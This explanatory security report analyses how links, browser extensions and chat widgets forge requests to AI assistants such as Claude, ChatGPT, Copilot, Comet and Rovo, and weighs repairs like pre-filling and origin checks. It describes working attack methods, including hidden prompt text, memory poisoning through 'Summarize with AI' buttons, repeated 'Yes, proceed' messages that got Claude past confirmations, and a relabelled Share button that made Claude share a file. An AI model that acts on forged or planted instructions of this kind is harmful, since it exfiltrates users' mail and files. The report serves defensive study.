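Another researcher had already independently reported the same flaw to Anthropic. According to Luz, version 1.1.2321 added the missing Send step, and Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* now describes the links as pre-filling a prompt for the user to review. A link can also name a folder for Claude to work in, and the application always asks the user to confirm the folder, even if she has trusted it before. Her earlier trust does not show that she wants to use the folder for whatever the link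 proposes.

### The same entry point in other assistants

The earliest of these cases involved Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. In August 2025 the browser-security vendor LayerX reported a flaw, since known as CometJacking, in which a link carried a query and a parameter named "collection". If Perplexity did not recognise the collection, the assistant answered from its memory of the user instead of searching the web. Perplexity's checks to stop private data from leaving did not detect data that the assistant had first encoded in base64, a common way to represent any data as plain characters.

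Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Valasys Media, a marketing site, reports that Perplexity later confirmed the flaw and said it had found the problem independently and patched it.

Varonis then found a series of similar flaws in Microsoft's assistants. Reprompt, published in January 2026, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which immediately ran the text in the link's q parameter. Copilot's safeguard for removing private data from web requests covered only the first attempt, so Varonis told the assistant to do everything twice. The link itself revealed little about what the attacker wanted, because later instructions came from the attacker's server, each based on the previous answer. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab.

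Varonis noted at the time that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations. But in June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar way into that version's search page. The q parameter there was meant for search terms, but Copilot also followed any instructions in it. The researchers told it to find an email and put the subject line, where security codes often appear, into the address of an image. Microsoft's page converted such images into harmless text only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The page allowed images from Microsoft's search engine Bing, so the request went to Bing, and Bing's server passed the subject line on by fetching a picture from the attacker's site.

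In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), also about Copilot Personal, the q parameter only pre-filled the box, but a second, undocumented parameter made the page submit the prompt. The researchers learned about it by asking Copilot why automatic sending was impossible. Its answers included the parameter's name and a description of the protections that had supposedly disabled it, but a link built with the parameter still submitted the prompt.

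Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports the same pattern in Rovo, the assistant from the business-software company Atlassian. The address of a Rovo chat normally includes an identifier for the user's organisation. An attacker could leave the identifier blank instead of guessing it, because Atlassian's site would then fill in the user's own.

| Flaw and product | What the link used | What the agent could reach | Repair |
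|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForger, ChatGPT's agent builder | A parameter with instructions for the builder | Services the user had already connected | OpenAI removed the parameter in June 2026 |
| PromptFiction, Claude Desktop | q in a claude:// link | Past conversations, and local files if the user had added the extension | The application pre-fills the prompt and waits |
| CometJacking, Perplexity's Comet | A query and the "collection" parameter | The assistant's memory, Gmail and Calendar | Perplexity first saw no impact and reportedly patched it later |
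| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | q | Personal details and past conversations | Microsoft patched it in January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot search | q, meant for search terms | Work email, calendar and shared files | Microsoft had patched it by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | q and an undocumented parameter | Connected mail, files and calendar, chat history and memory | Microsoft patched it in August 2026 |
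| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | A parameter for the chat prompt | Atlassian's products and connected services such as Slack | Atlassian had fixed it by August 2026 |

The attacks differ much more in how they send data out than in how they get in. The stolen data left by email, file storage, web requests or an image address, and a company that blocks one of these routes may leave others open. Some attacks do harm without sending any data out, such as by adding a false entry to the assistant's memory or deleting a file. Stopping a link from submitting its own prompt blocks all of these attacks, at least when the request arrives by link.

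OpenAI fixed AgentForger within days, while Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, which also included a separate flaw in how Copilot summarised web pages. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch in that time.

The official severity scores for SearchLeak reflect a disagreement about whether clicking the link counts as user interaction. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, partly because the attack needed the user to do something. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, on the view that it needed no user interaction. The victim has to click the link but takes no part in the request that follows.

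### Does pressing Send make a request genuine?

Restoring the need to press Send would stop several of these attacks, but it would not have stopped an earlier one on Claude's website. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) described that attack in March and named it Claudy Day. A link could pre-fill the input box with a prompt containing HTML tags, the codes that mark up a web page. The box did not display certain tags or the text inside them, but the site sent all of it to Claude when the user pressed Send.

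Suppose Ana opens such a link and sees a request to summarise the news. She wants a summary, so she presses Enter. Claude receives the request together with a stranger's instructions to search her past conversations and upload one of them. Ana really pressed the key, and she did so on the genuine page, but the attacker hid part of what she was acting on, as in clickjacking. The full prompt appears in the conversation afterwards, when the agent may already have finished.

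The researchers also found a way to bring people to the link without sending them a suspicious message. Google requires the address shown in an ad to match the host name of the link behind it. Anthropic's claude.com site had a redirect that could send visitors to any address, so an ad could display claude.com and still lead to the prepared prompt. Luz points out that Google's tools would have let an attacker show the ad only to people on a chosen list of email addresses.

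Anthropic fixed the hidden text before Luz published the attack, and later closed the redirect route. The repair of PromptFiction depends on the hidden-text fix.

Pressing Send shows that someone was present and chose to run the text as it appeared on the screen. It doesn't show that this person wrote the text or knew that someone else had. Claude Code tries to make the source clear. Anthropic says that a line reading "Prompt from an external link" stays below the input box until the user sends or clears the prompt. If the prompt is over 1,000 characters, the warning also gives its length and tells the user to scroll through all of it, because a long prompt can push instructions off the screen.

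The warning helps a user who is willing to read the prompt, but a link to Claude Desktop can carry roughly 14,000 characters, more than 2,000 words of English. Even reading every word may not be enough. In Reprompt, the attacker's server supplied the later instructions, so a user who read the whole first prompt could have seen that it told Copilot to follow instructions from a web address, but not what those instructions would be.

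Luz also suggests requiring the user's approval before the agent uses any tool in response to the first prompt of a conversation. A prompt from a link to a new conversation always comes first, so the rule would apply to every attack of this kind. But it would also interrupt people who typed the first prompt themselves, unless the application recorded where the text came from. PromptFiction's delayed instruction would still have passed this check, because it called for no tool use until the user made her own request.

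### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

Researchers built the attacks described so far as demonstrations. A milder technique, which Microsoft named AI recommendation poisoning in February 2026, has better evidence of real use. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button whose link contains instructions for an assistant to summarise the page, and then to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Assistants with a memory carry such instructions from one conversation to the next, so a single click could affect answers weeks later.

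Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites. The most aggressive tried to store whole passages of advertising copy in the assistant's memory. Companies use the technique partly because it takes almost no skill. Free software adds the buttons to a website, and its promoters sell the idea as a way to rank better in AI answers.

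The count shows that ordinary companies put instructions for other people's assistants into links, and that these links reach people's inboxes. It is a minimum, because it covers only links in email that Microsoft could see, and many of these summary buttons sit on web pages that nobody emails. The researchers did not report how many summary buttons they found without such an instruction, so the share that is manipulative can't be calculated from their figures. They counted only promotional prompts, so the figures also don't measure how often criminals use links to steal data.

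The figures are even weaker evidence of effect. Fifty prompts could have affected nobody or a great many people. A link changes a recommendation only if a user clicks it, the assistant runs the prompt and stores the instruction, and the assistant later recalls that memory in another conversation and gives it weight. Microsoft did not measure any of these steps. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot.

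Microsoft also describes the links in two different ways, as pre-filling a prompt and as running it when the user clicks. On Claude's website at the time, the user still had to press Enter to run the prompt, whereas Copilot Personal had run such prompts automatically until January.

Laboratory tests suggest that instructions planted in an agent's memory can fail to influence its later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, tested five memory systems and found that planted text could influence later tasks in all of them, though to very different degrees. In every system, the text affected the agent's immediate response more strongly than later tasks. One system, Mem0, stored about 61 per cent of the planted texts at first, and 77 per cent after the researchers tuned the wording to it. The risk is therefore real, but nobody can use the number of buttons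 to calculate how many recommendations have been altered.

These prompts are also hard to classify as forged or genuine. Half of the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button asks for the summary the reader wants, but the other half serves the company, and the button's label doesn't mention it. Search Engine Journal draws the same distinction in a discussion of share buttons. A link that only asks for a summary does what the reader expects, but she isn't told when a link will also change what her assistant remembers. Both links come from the same page and need the same click, and only their wording differs, so a check on the request's source would treat them alike.

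### What the repairs cost

When a link pre-fills a prompt instead of submitting it, a person at a keyboard only has to read the prompt and press a key to send it. This delays a reader who wants an article summarised by about a second. An engineer who follows a link from an alert may even benefit from the pause, because she can adapt the question to the failure she is investigating. Pre-filling may be a bigger obstacle for a company that wants to plant a memory in the assistant, but that is no reason to keep auto-submission.

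A script can open a deep link, but the prompt then stays in the box until someone sends it, so links are no longer convenient for scripts. Anthropic offers a separate mode in which a script runs Claude Code directly and collects the output. This mode suits automation better, and a web page cannot start it merely by getting someone to click. However, when a job runs without the user, it is still unclear whose request it is carrying out.

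Waiting for the user to press Enter works less well for shared searches. Someone who sends a colleague a link to a search expects it to open on the results, and a page that waits would look broken. The site could run the text immediately and treat it as search terms, never as instructions. But that is hard to guarantee when the same language model interprets both, and people like these search pages because they can ask in ordinary sentences.

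When OpenAI removed the AgentForger parameter, links lost pre-filling as well as auto-submission. A manager could no longer send staff a link to the builder with a useful agent's description already filled in, and would have to send the text for them to paste. Probably few people relied on this, and the danger was unusually large. For prompts in links to ChatGPT's ordinary chat page, OpenAI chose to check the source of the request instead.

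A link that carries a long prompt is convenient, but the prompt is harder to review. Anthropic suggests that a team store a long procedure in its code repository as a "skill", a saved set of instructions, so that the link only has to name it. The user then reads one line and approves the skill's name, not its instructions, which is reasonable if she trusts the people who can edit the repository. A stranger's link could call up the same skill but could not change its contents.

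Other companies' precautions add to the inconvenience. GitHub, where many teams keep their documentation, removes Claude Code links from the pages it displays and leaves only the labels, so readers have to copy the address from a block of text and paste it into the browser. An organisation can also stop Claude Code from registering as the program that opens its links, which protects staff from hostile links but also stops useful ones from working.

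Asking for confirmation only where it is needed can preserve some of the speed. Fabric Agents, for example, does not show a confirmation for links that only fill in a prompt. Qoder stops twice for every link, including a colleague's. Craft's setting avoids any delay, but it lets anyone who can get a user to click a link send a prompt to that user's agent.

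## How much does the source of a request prove?

A site that waits for the user to press Send leaves her to judge the prompt. It could instead check where the link came from, run prompts from sources it trusts and hold back the rest. This is called origin binding, and it means that a program accepts a request only if it verifiably comes from an expected origin. It works well against cross-site request forgery, because a forged bank transfer request comes from a site other than the bank's. OpenAI used origin binding to repair ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it to protect Claude's browser extension. Researchers then found several ways to send the extension forged requests from an expected origin.

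### Links that ran prompts in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's website also accepted prompts in the q parameter of a URL, and in early 2025 it submitted them as soon as the page loaded. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), an advisory from a security vendor, describes a link containing a prompt for ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that rule in its memory. To be stealthier, an attacker could use a link that only requests a summary of a web page, and put the harmful instructions on that page. Other parameters let the attacker choose the model and turn on web search.

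Tenable reported the flaw on 15 April 2025. OpenAI released a fix to 1 per cent of users a week later and to everyone by the end of the month, but on 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI replied that auto-submission now depended on the Sec-Fetch-Site header, the browser's label for a request's source. OpenAI had also improved another safeguard, safe_url. The repair took almost three months. OpenAI later fixed AgentForger in four days by removing the parameter, which is much simpler than deciding which links may use it.

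Tenable's advisory does not list the header values that let a prompt run. Whatever rule OpenAI chose, the header limits what the rule can decide.

| How Ana opens the link | Value of Sec-Fetch-Site | What the server can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types or pastes the address, or opens a bookmark | none | No website caused the request | Who wrote the prompt in the address |
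| She clicks a link on the trade-fair page | cross-site | Another site caused the request | Whether she wanted the prompt to run |
| She clicks a link on ChatGPT's own site | same-origin, or same-site from another subdomain | One of the site's own pages caused the request | Who put the link on that page |
| She clicks a link in a separate email program | Probably none, but it may depend on the browser | At most, that no web page caused the request | Who sent the email, and whether she wanted the prompt to run |

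The check is most useful against a link on another site. It would have stopped the "Programme" link from running its prompt, even if the attacker had redirected Ana through a trusted site. It also stops prompts from running when the link is one a colleague has put on the firm's internal website, or even one on OpenAI's company pages, since openai.com and chatgpt.com are different sites.

Whether a link on ChatGPT's own site is safer depends on who can put links there. If a site displays text from its users, such as publicly shared conversations, a stranger's link can appear on one of its pages. The browser will label the resulting request "same-origin", although nobody at OpenAI wrote the link.

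Links in email are harder to classify. If Ana reads her mail on a website, a link in a message is a link on another site, so the browser sends "cross-site". A separate email program instead passes the address to the operating system, which opens it in the browser. Because the link didn't come from a web page, the browser has no origin to compare with ChatGPT's. W3C concedes that the category "none" is poorly defined. A browser will send "none" if it treats an address from another program like a typed one, but may send "cross-site" if it treats the address as foreign. A site that relies on the difference has to test it in each browser.

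Attackers often send links by email, so a site that runs prompts from requests marked "none" may run a forged prompt that Ana opens from her email program. Refusing to run them would also block people who have set up ChatGPT as a search engine in the address bar, and they perhaps have the best reason to want auto-submission. The cautious choice is to run prompts automatically only when the site's own pages made the link, and to pre-fill the box for everything else.

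The site must also check the link's source when ChatGPT's page loads, or record it then, because only the request that loads the page contains evidence of that source. The page submits the prompt in a second request, which is "same-origin" because it comes from ChatGPT's own page. A server that checked only the second request would find nothing wrong.

### A supplier's code on Anthropic's subdomain

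Claude in Chrome, also called Claude for Chrome, is a browser extension that opens Claude in a side panel. From there, Claude can read pages, click links and fill in forms on any site where the user is signed in. Anthropic's website can send messages to the extension, so the extension needs a rule for which pages to accept messages from.

At first, the extension accepted messages from claude.ai and all of its subdomains. The security firm Koi found that one kind of message, meant for a new-user demonstration, could carry any prompt, which the extension passed to Claude as a request from the user. An attacker therefore needed only to run a script on one claude.ai subdomain, and Koi looked for a subdomain where that was possible.

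One claude.ai subdomain hosted code from Arkose Labs, which supplies the puzzles Anthropic used to keep automated visitors out. Koi's researcher noticed a version number in the code's address, tried earlier numbers and found an old release still online. That release accepted messages from any website and displayed their text as HTML without checking it, so an attacker could hide a script in the text.

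Koi called the attack ShadowPrompt. The attacker's page loaded the old puzzle in an invisible frame and sent it a message containing a script. The script ran on the subdomain and sent a prompt to the extension, which accepted it because the subdomain's address ended in claude.ai. The victim only had to visit the attacker's page. By Koi's account, the attacker could have used the prompt to tell Claude to send email, read files in Google Drive or steal a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail account. The extension had more than three million users.

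Anthropic confirmed the report within a day in December 2025, and on 15 January it released a version of the extension that accepted messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai. Koi checked that the attack no longer worked. Arkose repaired the puzzle in February, which also protected people who had not updated.

Both mistakes in ShadowPrompt concerned origins. The puzzle never checked where its messages came from, and the extension trusted more addresses than it needed to. A strict origin check was the right fix, and it probably had no downside for users, because no other subdomain had an obvious need to send Claude instructions.

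### The right origin and the wrong sender

In April 2026 LayerX sent the same kind of message from claude.ai itself, using a second browser extension. An attacker might disguise such an extension as something useful.

Extensions can add their own scripts to web pages, as ad blockers do to remove ads. Chrome normally keeps these scripts apart from the page's own, but an extension can set its script to run as part of the page. LayerX's extension did this on claude.ai, and its script sent a prompt to Claude's extension. The prompt came from exactly https://claude.ai, so it passed the new check. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed.

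LayerX stresses that its extension needed no special permissions. The extension did have to declare a script that would run on claude.ai, so the attack still required the victim to install an extension with access to that site. But through Claude, the extension could also reach sites it couldn't access directly. In its demonstrations, LayerX had Claude share a file from Google Drive with an outsider and copy code from a private GitHub repository. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

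Claude was supposed to ask the user before taking sensitive steps such as sending email. LayerX got past this by having its script repeatedly send "Yes, proceed". Claude eventually went ahead, even when it had asked for a more specific answer. The request and the confirmation used the same channel, so anyone who could forge a request could also forge its confirmation. LayerX concludes that the extension did not tie an approval to a particular action.

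Claude still refused some actions, such as sharing a company's Drive files outside the company. The researchers got around this by changing the page Claude was looking at. They removed words such as "private", relabelled the "Share" button as "Request feedback", and told Claude to click it. Claude clicked the button, which looked harmless, and shared the file. Changing a Google Drive page presumably requires an extension with access to Google Drive, so this step needs a more powerful attacker than the forged message does.

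Anthropic told LayerX within a day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but added an approval step in Claude's side panel. This was an obstacle because other extensions cannot click buttons in the panel.

LayerX found two ways around the approval step Anthropic had added. The original attack still worked for users who had chosen a mode called "Act without asking", in which no approval appeared. For users who had not chosen it, an attacker could open a separate side panel that behaved as if they had. The approval step covered the action but did not establish who had sent the request.

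### Nine tasks and a forged click

In May, Anthropic also stopped the page from sending any text other than the name of one of nine tasks, whose prompts Anthropic had written into the extension. Three were practice exercises for new users. Three used the delivery service DoorDash, the sales software Salesforce and the property site Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

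The security vendor Manifold Security found that another extension could still start these tasks. The Hacker News, a security news site, explains that Claude's extension watched claude.ai for a click on a particular button and read the task's name from that button. It did not check the click's isTrusted property, so it accepted clicks from scripts as well as from people. A second extension could create the button, choose a task and generate the click. The site examined version 1.0.80 itself in July 2026 and confirmed that the check was missing.

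Limiting the prompts greatly reduced what a forger could do, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that it did not restrict who could send them. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 if the user had turned on "Act without asking".

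The higher score seems to overstate what an attacker can do. A forger who starts the Gmail task can't tell Claude where to send the mail, and LayerX had found that a page could not see into the side panel. But some tasks do make changes. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026) reports that one finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links, while another modifies sales leads. An attacker could also email the victim planted instructions and then start the task that makes Claude read the email. Anthropic's defences against indirect prompt injection would then have to stop Claude from following those instructions.

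Manifold proposes a one-line fix that ignores clicks generated by scripts. It would stop the demonstrated attack, but the attacker's script would still control the page and could still create the button, make it transparent and stretch it across the whole window. The user's next real click would then land on the button, and the browser would correctly mark that click as trusted. The fix is an improvement because the attacker would have to wait for a person to click something, but it would leave the user open to this kind of attack, known as clickjacking.

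Manifold also found that the side panel skipped its permission checks if its address contained a certain parameter. A warning banner appeared only after the panel had started in that mode. Nobody outside the extension could set the parameter at the time, so Anthropic treated the report as informational and not as a vulnerability. Manifold is concerned that a later mistake might let an outsider set it, which would let the forged click take effect without the user's approval.

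Anthropic closed the report about the click because it was already tracking the wider problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, but the relevant code was unchanged in July. No patch existed on 14 July.

### What Anthropic changed after July

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the extension's side panel with Cowork, its agent for general office work (TechRadar, *Claude Cowork is coming to your Chrome browser*, August 13). Later that month it announced that the extension was generally available, after a beta that had been open to all paying users since December 2025. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* doesn't mention ClaudeBleed or the forged click, so it is unclear whether switching to the new panel removed the code Manifold examined.

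The announcement does describe a change that affects both. Claude now approves actions by itself if it judges them safe, unless the user turns this off. A classifier, a separate model that sorts inputs into categories, compares each action with what the user originally asked for and blocks any that does not match. 9to5Mac adds that Claude still asks before making a purchase or sharing personal data.

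This should help when a web page contains instructions meant to divert Claude from a real task. Anthropic tested the extension with attacks from professional testers, who planted instructions in content Claude would read. Without additional safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8 per cent against Opus 5. With the classifier and with probes that look for planted instructions, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5.

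These figures do not measure protection against a forged request. If another extension tells Claude to read the user's mail, that instruction takes the place of the user's request, and reading the mail matches the instruction perfectly. The classifier could still block an action that was dangerous in itself, but it can't detect that the user never asked for the task unless it receives separate evidence of where the request came from. Automatic approval of such a task may even remove the question that would have warned the user.

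### Other assistants that trust one page

Other assistants besides Claude have this weakness. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how Gal Weizman, a researcher at the vendor Forever Security, used one method against five products. In each, the part of the assistant that acts in the browser accepts commands from a single trusted page. For the assistant in Chrome, that page is gemini.google.com.

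Weizman's extension needed one permission to change web pages and another to change the browser's network traffic. With both, it put its own code into the trusted page and sent commands from there. It could control the agent in four of the products. In Chrome, it could instead turn on the camera and microphone and read files from the computer. According to Forever Security, Perplexity's Comet was the worst affected because its agent had such broad powers. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July.

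Companies disagreed about how serious this was. Google and Perplexity each paid $7,000 for the report, Microsoft paid $5,000, and Anthropic paid $600. The official severity score was 8.8 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. The products exposed different things, which explains some of the difference. The flaws are also hard to rate because the victim must already have installed a harmful extension, which can do plenty of damage without an AI assistant.

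A malicious extension with access to every site, which many ad blockers have, would gain little by sending Claude forged requests, because it could read Gmail directly. An extension with access only to Claude's site would gain much more, because it could use Claude to reach everything else. An extension that was harmless when installed can also become harmful later, if an attacker compromises an update or exploits a flaw in the extension.

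A later attack went from the browser to the rest of the computer. Dispatch was a feature that let people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on a computer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to it. A script on the claude.ai page could therefore open Dispatch and send messages to the desktop agent as the user.

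In the demonstration, Weizman's script asked Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. When Claude hesitated, the script sent a reassuring message, posing as the user. Claude also asked for permission, but the "Allow" buttons appeared in the web page, and the script checked for them every second and clicked any it found. Claude installed the package, which then opened the Calculator, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything. Weizman argues that a signed-in session is not evidence that the user authorised a command on her computer.

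He tested this with the browser and Claude Desktop on one machine. He says an extension on a home computer could also have reached a work laptop if both used the same Claude account, because Dispatch connected devices, but he did not demonstrate it. He makes the same claim about two other Claude features but has not published a test of either.

According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the researchers reported the flaw in May, and Anthropic accepted the report as valid but had already found the flaw internally. In October, Anthropic told them it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. In early November, some existing users could still use Dispatch "for now", according to the help page, and the researchers said the attack still worked.

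### What an origin identifies

A message's origin identifies the site where the code that sent it was running. If the origin is https://claude.ai, some script on that site sent the message. Anthropic may have written the script, or it may have come from a supplier, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the page, or an extension the user installed. The browser gives all these scripts the same origin once they run as part of the page.

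Browsers use origins to keep websites apart effectively. A stranger's site could not have sent the ClaudeBleed message directly, and after January 2026 a script on another claude.ai subdomain could not have sent it either. Extensions are a deliberate exception, because people install them to change how websites work. An origin check therefore excludes other websites but not software that the user has allowed into the trusted page.

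Even if a site could verify who wrote every script, that would not establish what the user wanted. When ChatGPT's page submitted a prompt from a link, OpenAI had written the code that submitted it and the code was running in the right place, but someone else had written the prompt.

The check is still worth having. It takes little effort, most users never notice it, and it blocks requests from every website the user merely visits. Those sites are a much larger group of possible attackers than the makers of her extensions. But it is a mistake to let a request through to her mailbox solely because it passed the check.

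### Signatures and single-use approvals

LayerX recommends that the page and the extension authenticate their messages, for example with signed requests. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid digital signature, and the extension would reject any message without one.

This works only if the attacker's script cannot use the key. If claude.ai's page holds the key, a script running in the same page can probably read it or call the function that signs messages. Moving the key to Anthropic's server doesn't solve the problem if the server signs anything that arrives from the page with a valid session cookie. The attacker's script would send the forged request, the browser would attach the cookie, and the server would sign it. The signature would then prove only that the request had passed through Anthropic's server, which was already known.

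A signature would help if it depended on something outside the page's control. For example, the user could confirm the task in the extension's own panel, and the extension could sign it there. The page could still propose a task, but the user could authorise it only in the panel. Most of the protection would come from the panel's isolation.

LayerX also suggests accepting messages from a list of named extensions instead of from a web origin. Chrome can identify an extension that contacts another one directly, so an attacker's extension could be rejected for not being on the list. In ClaudeBleed, however, the message arrived as if from a web page, so Chrome could not identify the extension that sent it. The remedy would work by blocking all messages from the page, and Anthropic would lose any features that used them.

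LayerX's last proposal is to tie each approval to one action and let it work only once. Before Claude sent an email, the extension would create a random code, store it with the recipient and text, and ask the user to approve the email. If she agreed, the extension would send that email and discard the code. Changing the recipient would require a new approval, and an attacker could not reuse an old one.

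This would have stopped the script that kept sending "Yes, proceed", because ordinary text in the conversation would no longer count as approval. But the attack on Dispatch would still have worked, because the script clicked a real "Allow" button for every action Claude proposed, so each action would have received its own valid, single-use approval. The user has to approve actions somewhere the attacker's script cannot click, as in the side panel of version 1.0.70.

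Checking that the user's approval matches the executed action would not have helped with the relabelled button either. Claude would have asked to click "Request feedback", the user would have approved exactly that click, and the click would have shared the file. The check is useful only if the description the user sees is true.

### What strict checks break

A strict check in ChatGPT only slightly delays people who use links from other sites, because they have to press Send, and it doesn't delay people who start from ChatGPT's own pages.

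Strict checks block more legitimate commands in a browser extension, because many of those commands come from outside the browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) lists several features that depend on such commands. The coding agent Claude Code can test a web page in the user's browser, Claude Desktop can hand over part of a task, and the extension can run recurring tasks on a schedule. A rule that accepted only clicks in the side panel would break all of these features.

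The extension could keep a list of programs allowed to send it commands. This would identify Claude Code as the sender of a command, but it wouldn't show who gave Claude Code the task, which might have come from a link or from instructions in a file. The task's source matters because, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* explains, the tabs that Claude Code opens share the browser's sign-ins. Each program in the chain would have to pass on a record of where the request came from. If a program left that record out, a stranger's request would look like the program's own.

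One of Manifold's proposed fixes conflicts with scheduled tasks. Manifold wants the side panel always to start in the mode that asks for approval, but the parameter that skips permission checks exists for tasks that run while the user is away. Under the fix, those tasks would wait for approval until the user came back. Anthropic could instead store the permission with the saved task, where a web address cannot change it. The task would still run unattended, but an outsider who opened the panel could not skip the permission checks.

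Rejecting clicks generated by scripts causes less trouble, though an extension that clicks buttons for people who find a mouse difficult might stop working on that button. This drawback seems acceptable for a button that can start an agent in someone's mailbox.

Without a complete repair, users have to protect themselves. Malwarebytes advised them in July to turn off "Act without asking", remove extensions they did not fully trust and be careful about giving Claude access to sensitive accounts. It also suggested disabling Claude's extension on computers used for confidential work. The advice is sound, but following all of it makes the extension much less useful, because its main benefit is that it works in accounts where the user is already signed in. An organisation can take the less drastic step of limiting Claude to approved websites. That would keep a forged request out of accounts the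 staff never meant Claude to use, but accounts on the approved sites would still be exposed.

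## When can a widget inside a conversation speak for the user?

Claude's browser extension was vulnerable because it accepted commands from a page that other software could alter. Chat applications now let third parties send messages into a conversation by design. A shop or hotel site can place a small interactive page, called a widget, among the replies, and the widget can communicate with the chat application. The user can then compare products or fill in a form without describing every choice.

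### How a widget gets into a conversation

Widgets build on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, which receives the model's tool calls through the chat application, called the host. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) defines an extension called MCP Apps, which lets a server supply pages as well as tools. The stable version dates from January 2026. OpenAI had already launched its own system for ChatGPT, with a developer kit called the Apps SDK, but in its *Reference* it now recommends the shared standard wherever the two overlap. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, counted 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory in May 2026, up from 122 in December.

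A server declares in advance which page belongs to which tool, so the host can inspect the page before anyone sees it. When the model calls the tool, the host displays the page in a frame and sends it the tool's input and result.

The specification requires the host to sandbox this frame, so the browser restricts what the page inside it can do. A host that is itself a web page must put the widget inside two nested frames, and the outer one must have a different origin from the host. The browser then stops the widget from reading the conversation or clicking the host's buttons. Claude's Dispatch feature lacked this separation, because its "Allow" buttons were in the same page as the attacker's script. The host must also block the widget's connections to any domain the server has not declared.

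The widget communicates with the host by posting messages. The host can identify which frame a message came from, so it can distinguish a widget's text from text in the input box. The model can distinguish them only if the host passes on the source of the text.

### What a widget can ask the host to do

A widget can affect the conversation in three main ways, and the specification leaves most decisions about consent to the host.

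| Widget's request | User's consent | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool on its own server | The host may ask for it | Nothing before the tool runs, because the call bypasses the model |
| Add a message to the conversation | The host may ask for it | Text that the host should keep under the label "user" |
| Update the model's context | Not mentioned, though the host may display the update | Text or data for later turns, with no label specified |

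Direct tool calls suit a button that refreshes a list of prices, which doesn't need the model. A server can reserve a tool for the model, and the host must then refuse a widget's call to it. By default, both the model and the widget can call every tool, so a shop that doesn't change the setting lets its widget call the purchase tool. Model Context Protocol's launch announcement (2026) lists user consent among the security measures, but only as something hosts "can require". OpenAI's documentation describes a widget's call as mirroring one from the model but doesn't specify whether the same confirmation prompt appears.

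A widget comes closest to speaking for the user when it sends a message. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages labelled with roles, such as system, user and tool, and developers train the models to give some roles more weight than others. A widget's message has the role "user", as typed text does, and the specification provides no separate field for its author. If a host follows the recommendation to keep that role and adds no label of its own, the model can tell the message from typed text only by its wording.

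ChatGPT's treatment of these messages has varied. Wang and colleagues report that five of the six models they tested received them in the tool role, which ranks below the user's, while GPT-5.2 Thinking received them in the user role. The paper's tables list GPT-5.5 Thinking among the five, but one passage says it received them in the user role. In *Bug*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that a widget's message appeared in the conversation but triggered no tool call, while the same text typed by hand did trigger one. The report is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, ChatGPT was treating the widget's message differently from typed text, which is safer for the user.

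A context update waits until a later turn instead of prompting a reply, and each new update replaces the widget's previous one. This is useful when a user ticks a filter in the widget and then asks a question that depends on it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a similar feature called a whisper, which does not appear as a turn in the conversation. OpenAI treats whispers as untrusted third-party input. A whisper cannot carry out actions directly, but the model can still act on its contents.

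### "Show details" and "buy it"

Suppose Ana has connected a shop to her chat application, and the shop's widget shows an office chair with a button labelled "Show details". She presses the button, and the widget sends the host the message "buy it".

Ana's click is real, but it happens inside the widget's frame, where the host can't see the click or the button's label. The host receives only the message, which it can verify came from the shop's widget and has the right format. Both checks succeed. The sandbox doesn't block the message, because the widget sent it through a permitted channel. If the host logs widgets' messages, as the specification advises, the log will help someone investigate afterwards.

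The model has little reason for suspicion either. Ana has been looking at chairs, so she could plausibly type "buy it" next. The model might ask her to confirm in the conversation, but the widget could send another message that says yes. LayerX's script got past Claude's questions the same way.

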